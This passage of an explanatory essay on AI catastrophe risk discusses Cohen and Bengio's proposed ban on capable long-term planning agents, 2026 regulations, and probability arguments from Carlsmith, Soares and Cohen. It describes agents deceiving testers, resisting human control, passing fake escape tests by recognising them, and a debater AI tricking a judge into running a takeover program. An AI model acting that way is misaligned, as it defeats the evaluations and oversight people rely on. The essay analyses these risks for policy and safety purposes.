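Bengio considers it very important that the guardrail be at least as smart as the agent it checks, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Somebody would therefore have to train it on the same scale as the best agents and keep improving it as those agents improved. Canada is contributing C$150 million to this work and Germany has promised €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. But a predictor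 that good would also be an excellent component for an agent, and nothing in the design stops someone from using it that way.

### Why tests can't clear a capable planner

Cohen and Bengio think some agents are too dangerous to build at all. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), which they wrote with Kolt, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents.

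They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to do more for a given goal over a long period. A weak agent could meet this definition, so the ban applies only to sufficiently capable ones.

Their argument starts from the Oxford paper's claim that agents that seek reward have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control. They think long-term planners with other kinds of goals have this incentive too.

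To find out whether an agent would act on that incentive, a tester could give it a real opportunity to escape, but the agent might take it. If the opportunity isn't real, a clever enough agent may notice and behave well, because it has to pass the test to get a real one. A dangerous agent could therefore pass. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, quotes the article's conclusion that governance should address systems "that cannot be safely tested".

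A tester could offer the agent a fake escape route to see whether it takes it. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that this would work until some agent realised the route was fake. He said that even hundreds of papers showing the method working on the best agents of the day would be irrelevant to agents that could recognise a test.

Cohen argues that passing a test isn't a good reason to deploy an agent that may have recognised the test. The tests of 2026 support him only in part. Models in Anthropic's simulations correctly wrote that they were in a simulation, but Claude Mythos 5 had also mistaken a real software registry for a simulated one, so it wasn't good at telling the difference. A failed test is still a good reason not to deploy an agent.

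This explains why the ban covers building as well as deployment. People can test an agent only after they have built it, so if the test itself is dangerous, a rule that applies at release comes too late.

### How the ban would work

Since a regulator can't safely wait for an agent to demonstrate that it can escape, the ban has to depend on how developers make the agent. It would work roughly like this:

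1. The law defines long-term planning agents.
2. Regulators list the abilities that would let an agent escape human control and take over infrastructure.
3. They estimate what resources and training could produce those abilities.
4. They treat any planner that a developer trains with enough resources to *potentially* have those abilities as dangerously capable, even if it has never shown them.
5. Nobody may build such a planner until there is a way to verify that it would be safe.

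Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and production controls to prevent illegal development. Reports would help a regulator find out who had the necessary resources and what they were doing with them. Controls on those resources would allow a project to be stopped before the agent existed.

The obvious resource to measure is training computation. Suppose regulators think that 10^27 operations might be enough for a dangerous planner, and set the limit at 10^26 to be safe. A developer couldn't train a model above that limit to pursue a company's profits over many years, but could still train one that only imitates people, because Cohen would exempt pure imitators. Cohen wouldn't commit to an actual figure, but suggested ten to the power of twenty-something, or maybe thirty-something, depending on the next few years.

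A national law wouldn't bind developers abroad. Cohen suggested that the United States could restrict other countries' access to the necessary hardware, or sign treaties under which those countries adopt similar rules and each side verifies that the other complies. If a ban wasn't yet politically possible, he thought more openness about companies' safety tests could help in the meantime.

### Objections to the ban

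Many systems would be hard to classify. Cohen called the chatbots of 2024 an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and reinforcement learning, and counted them as reinforcement learners, but not very strong ones. The research model that OpenAI trained to be highly persistent is harder to regard as merely imitating people. A developer might also combine a short-horizon model with a memory and a program that keeps giving it the next task, and the whole system might then be a long-term planner even though none of its parts is.

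Cohen accepts that the boundary will be rough and that the ban will stop some harmless systems. He says that better research could narrow the ban, but that waiting until the boundary is precise would be too dangerous. That is a reasonable answer if the danger is close and severe, but a developer today still couldn't use it to work out whether a particular agent would be legal.

Osogami objects to using training computation as the test because much of an agent's ability to reason and plan can come from the computation it does while people are using it. An agent could therefore stay under the limit and still plan very well. That computation is also hard to measure, since one run can reuse the results of another, many people can run the same agent at once, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear point at which training ends. Osogami would keep training computation as one measure among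 several. This seems right, since the ban and a limit on autonomous operation could each cover cases the other misses.

A developer might secretly break a ban on building AI, but such a ban has one advantage over rules about use. Few organisations have the hardware to train the most capable models, whereas a great many people can deploy one carelessly. This advantage will shrink if better methods let developers produce the same abilities with much less computation.

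The ban would also prevent whatever good these planners might have done. Cohen agrees that some possible long-term planners would be "not only benign but magnificent". But he argues that nobody knows how to make those while avoiding the dangerous ones, and that governments should relax the ban once somebody does. In the meantime, imitators and systems like Scientist AI could do some of the same work, though probably not all of it. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how likely a capable planner would be to take an opportunity to escape. If Thorstad is right that severe misalignment is unlikely, the ban would give up a lot for little extra safety.

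### The rules in late 2026

The main rules of late 2026 stop well short of a ban on building capable planners. Only the companies' own rules directly restrict what agents can reach:

| Measure | Status | What it requires | Does it restrict deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training rule | Company policy | No live internet access during training | Yes |
| Anthropic's rule for internal tests | Company policy | A similar restriction on internet access | Yes |
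| EU Code of Practice | A code linked to the EU's AI Act | Assessing and reducing the risk of loss of control | Only if the company has to limit deployment to reduce the risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Law | Recording and reporting serious incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Identifying, responding to and reporting critical safety incidents, including loss of control | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed law | A means of shutdown | No |
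| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |

The two company rules are examples of least privilege. They restrict deployment in the wide sense, but they don't limit what customers can connect the finished models to, and the companies can change the rules.

Stix and colleagues cite the EU code and SB 53 as signs that lawmakers are taking loss of control seriously. The code's duty to reduce the risk could lead a company to hold back a model, depending on how the company assesses the risk. SB 53's duties concerning critical safety incidents apply once something has gone wrong. The 2024 proposal would instead require developers to report to regulators before building the agent.

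Even a duty to report incidents after they happen depends on how those incidents are defined. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, notes that OpenAI didn't report one incident, involving the software registry RubyGems, and hasn't said whether it reported a breach in Australia. LawAI thinks this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents the duty covers.

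President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. An outside auditor could find a badly configured test environment before an agent does, but the accord doesn't stop a company from running the test.

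The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is about being able to turn a system off. That would help against agents that haven't copied themselves elsewhere, but only if somebody decides to use the switch. OpenAI's staff were already able to stop the hacking test in June, but the people on call saw no need to.

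## Does stating the danger as a conditional weaken or strengthen the case?

A ban on careless deployment achieves little if nearly everyone would have been careful anyway, or if careful deployment is almost as dangerous. The warning "if people deploy advanced AI carelessly, catastrophe is likely" doesn't establish how many people would be careless without a ban, or how much safer careful deployment would be. People also easily hear it as "catastrophe is likely".

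### From a conditional to a total risk

To work out the total risk, we need three quantities: the chance that somebody deploys a dangerous system carelessly (c), the risk of catastrophe if that happens (r), and the risk if everyone is careful (s). Then

total risk = c × r + (1 − c) × s

The four invented people in this table all accept the same warning, that careless deployment carries a 60% risk of catastrophe:

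| | Chance of carelessness | Risk given carelessness | Risk given care | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 60% | 1% | 2.2% |
| Ben | 20% | 60% | 1% | 12.8% |
| Chloe | 90% | 60% | 1% | 54.1% |
| Dan | 20% | 60% | 50% | 52% |

Ana accepts the warning but isn't very worried, because she trusts people to be careful. Chloe and Dan both think catastrophe is slightly more likely than not, but perfect care would cut the risk to 1% by Chloe's estimate and only to 50% by Dan's. Dan therefore has much more reason to want nobody to build the system.

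The formula can also be written as s + c × (r − s), so carelessness adds c × (r − s) to the risk. Anyone who blames carelessness for most of the danger is therefore assuming that r is much larger than s, meaning that care greatly reduces the risk, but the warning gives only r.

### Why multiplication doesn't single out a cause

If the risk given care is tiny, the total risk is roughly c × r. For Ben this is 20% × 60%, or 12%. Halving either the chance of carelessness or the risk given carelessness brings it down to 6%. Likewise, if a disaster needs a capable system, a harmful goal, wide access and slow supervision, halving the chance of any one of these halves the chance of disaster, as long as the others stay the same. So we can't conclude from the arithmetic alone that carelessness is the decisive factor.

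One factor can still matter more than another because it may be easier to halve, or because changing it may also change other factors. For example, a developer that delays a release to tighten access also gains time to test the system.

Taking the same number of percentage points off a factor reduces the product more when the factor is low. Taking 30 points off a factor of 95% cuts the product by about a third, but taking 30 points off a factor of 40% cuts it by three quarters. Upward revisions can also matter more for low factors. If we learned that a factor we had put at 40% was certain, our estimate would grow to two and a half times its size, whereas learning the same about a factor of 95% would hardly change it.

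### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith multiplies six premises to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power. By an existential catastrophe he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The second column of figures comes from superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events, whose views the company Good Judgment collected on the same premises in 2023:

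| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and understand power, at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
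| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith put the total probability at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, but he treats both figures as rough. His lowest and highest plausible inputs gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and he writes that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also suspects that such specific visions of the future are generally wrong, and notes that most of the people he discusses AI with are heavily selected for being worried about it.

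Carlsmith's argument has no separate premise for carelessness. Carelessness affects both the third premise, which covers whether anyone will be tempted to use unsafe systems, and the fourth, which requires somebody to deploy one and fail to respond well to earlier, smaller failures, so we can't work out the chance of carelessness from his estimate. The argument also leaves out some disasters caused by carelessness. In a later exchange, he mentioned cases in which safe systems are easy to build "but we mess up anyway", which would make the third premise false.

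The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the others, so most of the disagreement is about how bad things would get after deployment. When they estimated the overall risk directly, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their median answers for the separate premises. Those medians don't have to multiply to the overall median, but a gap that large suggests that the method affects the estimate. Carlsmith writes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that their arguments hadn't moved him much, and that the last premise seems to him largely a question of ethics.

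### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures for the last two stages would have left Trump with a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

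Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which somebody makes an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. An online entry on the *multiple stage fallacy* describes several ways this can go wrong:

- People don't update enough when they imagine the earlier steps succeeding. A world in which Trump has won four stages is probably one in which he is a strong candidate.
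- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so a step they treat as necessary may not be.
- They avoid extreme probabilities. If they put every step somewhere in the middle, a longer list always gives a smaller answer.

Nate Soares applied this criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that if someone is reasonably uncertain about each step, a six-step argument will tend towards a probability of one in 64, or about 1.6%, and a three-step argument towards one in eight, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Carlsmith had restated his argument with only three premises and still got about 5%, but he already knew his answer to the longer version when he did so.

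Even Soares, a critic of the method, got a lower answer with more steps. He got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, and thought both were too low. The drop was small because he was willing to give individual steps probabilities such as 95%.

He also pointed out that somebody could break survival into steps instead. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying their probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. The method lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome somebody describes as needing several things to happen.

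Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, for instance if timelines are short but the problem is easy. More generally, he argued that some outcomes do require several things to happen. Being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after winning the lottery, is very unlikely however anyone phrases it. A good argument has as many steps as the outcome requires, and if one underlying cause links several steps, that cause should be a separate step.

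Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if each probability takes account of the earlier steps and every step is necessary, so calling an argument multiple-stage doesn't seem to refute it. A critic still has to show which probability is wrong.

A recent dispute shows how hard this can be. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through misaligned AI at 2.6%, by multiplying the chances that five safeguards would fail. He knew about the fallacy and thought he had avoided it by estimating each chance on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares' institute, replied that stating this assumption is not enough if the later probabilities still reflect general optimism. He added that the same method can exaggerate a danger. For example, giving humanity a 99% chance of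 surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years sounds modest, but it implies a 63% chance of extinction.

People also make the opposite mistake when they don't multiply the probabilities. Farnam Street quotes a 1974 account of studies in which people tended to overestimate the chance that several things would all happen. Some people even judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports that this happens at rates of 80% or more for some events. A vivid story about how an AI system escapes could therefore seem more convincing with every added detail, even though each detail makes it less likely. Writing down the steps protects against this.

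### Cohen's five ways to survive

Cohen works from the other direction in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, his 2022 essay. He lists ways in which humanity could survive AI that is capable of taking over the world, and adds up their probabilities:

- Governments outlaw the dangerous kinds and successfully enforce the laws: 20%.
- A small group stops everyone from deploying them, using ordinary weapons, spyware or less advanced AI: 15%.
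- A small group does the same using a very advanced AI system that it has built safely: 13%.
- Hardly anyone is careless, even without laws: 3%.
- Many people are careless, but at least one of the Oxford paper's assumptions turns out to be false for every agent they run: 10%.

These add up to 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Cohen chose figures more optimistic than he believes, so his own estimate of the risk is higher.

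Cohen estimates a 3% chance that people will have enough sense to avoid the danger. This means there are never ten or more people, companies or AI systems running such agents without trying to avoid the paper's assumptions. The 3% also includes the possibility that AI stops improving before it gets that far. Cohen points out that even nine careless operators could cause a catastrophe, but he generously counts that case as survival.

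His idea of carelessness differs from the one used so far. A developer who met a strict safety standard set beforehand, but had never heard of the Oxford paper, could still count as careless on his list. If other precautions work, the chance that nobody is dangerously careless is higher than 3%. Because the probabilities of the routes are added together, an extra percentage point on any route lowers the risk by one point. This route is therefore no more decisive than the others, though its probability has the most room to rise.

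The last route gets only 10% because a single exception would be enough to kill everyone. For example, if ten careless groups each ran an agent with an independent 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten were safe would be about 11%.

### How adding up escapes distorts the total

Cohen adds the probabilities of the five routes as if no two could succeed together, and he acknowledges that this is optimistic. If the routes were independent, the chance that all five would fail would be about 52%, not 39%. If they overlapped as much as possible, so that the other routes worked only in worlds where laws also worked, it would be 80%.

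*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the corresponding error, in which someone who lists many ways for an event to happen, and slightly overestimates each one, can make almost anything look likely. In Cohen's case the event is survival, so this error would make the risk look too small. Cohen's sum can also exceed 100% for readers who are more sceptical than he is. If a reader gives Turner's objection to the Oxford argument an even chance of being right, and therefore raises the last route from 10% to 50%, the total chance of survival comes to 101%.

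Cohen's assumption that every future he hasn't listed ends in catastrophe pushes his estimate of the risk up. His figures may be optimistic about each of the safe routes he lists, but they leave out any he missed. For instance, well-behaved AI systems might defend people against a dangerous one after its release. Cohen would probably reply that an AI system able to take over the world would overcome them, but there may be other ways of avoiding catastrophe that he hasn't thought of.

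Cohen also breaks some of the routes into steps, which makes survival look less likely for the reasons Soares gave. He tries to avoid this with the legal route, which needs 13 conditions, mostly that a particular country passes a ban. He puts each condition between 50% and 90%, and multiplying them as if they were independent gives about one in 1,000. He gives 30% instead, because he hopes that countries would act together, and then lowers it to 20% to allow for poor enforcement. A reader who doubted that countries would act together could put the chance of this route working close to zero.

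Cohen's 39% and Carlsmith's 5% are also estimates of different things. Cohen assumes that somebody deploys human-level AI by 2070, and he sets no date by which the catastrophe has to happen. Carlsmith's estimate ends in 2070 and includes a 35% chance that nobody can build the relevant systems by then. If we assume that somebody can, his original figure rises to about 8%. The rest of the gap comes partly from Cohen's lack of a deadline and partly from disagreement about people and machines.

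### When the condition weakens the case

A warning that depends on carelessness gives little reason to worry if carelessness is unlikely and care works, as Ana believes. The same is true if people lose nothing by avoiding the danger, as with Cohen's button on Mars, but holding back an AI agent can be expensive.

A vague condition weakens the case more. Bengio and colleagues warned that people may lose control of AI "without sufficient caution". If a disaster happens, anyone can conclude that people weren't cautious enough, and if none happens, that they were. Because the warning fits both outcomes, it can't be wrong, but it also can't help anyone predict which will happen. "Sufficiently advanced" causes a similar problem in Cohen's argument, because he can describe any agent that hasn't taken over the world as not yet advanced enough.

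Defining carelessness beforehand largely answers the fair criticism that conditional warnings are unfalsifiable. Careless deployments that do no harm then count as evidence against the warning, and careful ones that end in disaster count as evidence against the idea that care is enough. If careless deployments of some kind of system each carried an independent 60% risk of harm, five in a row would be harmless only about 1% of the time. But evidence from weak systems is of little use for judging much stronger ones, and nobody could repeat a deployment that caused human extinction.

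Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers should expect to live long enough to see his claims confirmed or falsified, but they would learn fairly little from a single outcome. Someone who gave a 5% chance of catastrophe would have given a 95% chance that humanity is still in control in 2070, while Soares, who gave catastrophe 77%, would have given 23%. Survival would favour the lower estimate by about four to one, which is useful evidence but not enough to refute the higher one.

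Some individual steps could provide evidence sooner. Soares expects very few AI systems to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. In his six-step version, he gave humanity only a 5% chance of escaping disempowerment after damage on that scale, while Carlsmith gave 60%. If people suffered such a disaster and then regained lasting control, that would favour Carlsmith's estimate for that step by about twelve to one.

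### When the condition strengthens the case

"If people are careless, catastrophe is likely" is easier to defend than "catastrophe is likely" because it doesn't predict how people will behave. It may also need fewer assumptions about the goals AI systems will have. Someone who doubts that trained systems will pursue reward, or that most goals lead to power-seeking, can still accept that an agent with an open-ended task, a bank account and no supervision is dangerous, because it might do great harm by misunderstanding an instruction or simply by persisting.

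Stating the danger as a conditional reduces the number of assumptions the case needs, but it still needs some. Different models behaved very differently in the UK AI Security Institute's tests under roughly the same conditions, so the risk given careless deployment still depends on the system. More severe harms also require more assumptions. An agent could empty a bank account because it misunderstood an instruction, but to explain how it could permanently defeat everyone trying to stop it, we would probably need to say more about its goals.

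People can also test parts of the conditional without waiting for a catastrophe. They can vary an agent's access in a simulation and count how often it does something harmful, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. They can check how many developers set a safety standard before deployment and how many met it. Carlsmith told Soares that it may be misleading to imagine a single "big red deploy button" pressed with no idea what will happen. He expects people to deploy systems in limited settings first, learn what goes wrong and withdraw access when they see problems. These early deployments would provide evidence about carelessness and its consequences, but only for failures that appear at that stage.

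Stating the danger as a conditional also helps people see what they could change. Ben's three numbers show that careful deployment would remove nearly all of the risk, whereas the 12.8% figure alone gives nobody a reason to choose one action over another. Harms makes this point about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a conditional. He says he and its authors "predict conditional doom, but also conditional hope". He objects when people lower their estimate because humanity might decide to stop, and then treat the low number as a reason to relax. Their estimate may be correct, but it is low only because they expect other people to act.

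The conditional form therefore strengthens the case for precautions more than it strengthens the forecast. Even Ana, who thinks there is only a one in 50 chance of careless deployment, has a reason to support an undemanding rule against it, because on her figures it accounts for more than half of the remaining risk. Bentham's Bulldog likewise thinks his 2.6% is high enough to justify doing much more to prevent a catastrophe.

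### "We will be careful"

People often hear "if" as "only if". When a father tells his son, "You'll be ill if you eat the whole cake," the son may reasonably conclude that half the cake is safe. A developer that hears "careless deployment is dangerous" may likewise conclude that careful deployment is safe, although the warning doesn't imply this. Because the developer also believes that it is careful, it may then conclude that its own deployment is safe.

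Safety measures can increase this false confidence. In his essay, Cohen criticises *debate*, a safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and each is supposed to expose the other's lies. Cohen thinks a very advanced debater could trick the judge into running a program that takes over the world. He complains that AI companies present such research as proof that they take safety seriously, "giving cover to massive teams" trying to build general AI as fast as possible. If the method works only on weaker systems, it may also make AI more profitable and attract more investment before anyone can make stronger systems safe.

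A real improvement in safety can raise the total risk if it leads people to deploy more systems. With invented figures, ten deployments that each carry an independent 2% risk of disaster have an 18% chance of at least one disaster. If a new precaution halves the risk per deployment to 1% but makes people confident enough to deploy 50 systems, the chance rises to 39%, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own system was safer than before.

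Precautions are still worthwhile. With the same precaution and only ten deployments, the chance of a disaster would have fallen to less than 10%. But "we will be careful" is incomplete unless the speaker also says how large the remaining risk is and how many times people will take it.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If people heed a warning, there may be no catastrophe, and the warning may then look foolish. Carlsmith thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted that nuclear weapons would spread further and be used more by 2021 than they were. He also notes that people have largely avoided human cloning, and that accidents at nuclear power stations contributed to a large, perhaps harmful, reduction in the use of nuclear power. It is hard to tell afterwards whether people avoided a danger or had exaggerated it.

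Stating the danger as a conditional makes the warning easier to assess, because the best evidence would come from developers who deployed AI carelessly. If some of them came to no harm, that is evidence against the warning, but the absence of a catastrophe doesn't test it if every developer was careful.

Forecasts of the total risk can also make themselves wrong, because people may react to them. Suppose Ben publishes his 12.8%, and the public is so alarmed that the chance of carelessness falls from 20% to 5%. The total risk is then about 4%. If he publishes that figure instead, people relax and the risk goes back up. A forecast of 8% would be right only if it worried people just enough to keep the chance of carelessness at about 12%. Ben's figure for the risk *given* carelessness avoids most of this problem. It might still change somewhat, because the developers who stay careless after a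 warning may be the most reckless.

People may also ignore the warning, and Soares expected them to waste even a very clear one. He pointed to the coronavirus pandemic, which did about $10 trillion of damage, and predicted that governments still wouldn't stop risky research on viruses. He thought restraining AI research would be even harder, because businesses stand to make huge profits from it. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but noted that people had reacted strongly to much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that if a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, governments might ban research and even threaten to bomb countries that built large computing centres. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but doubted that a first disaster would be so conveniently limited.
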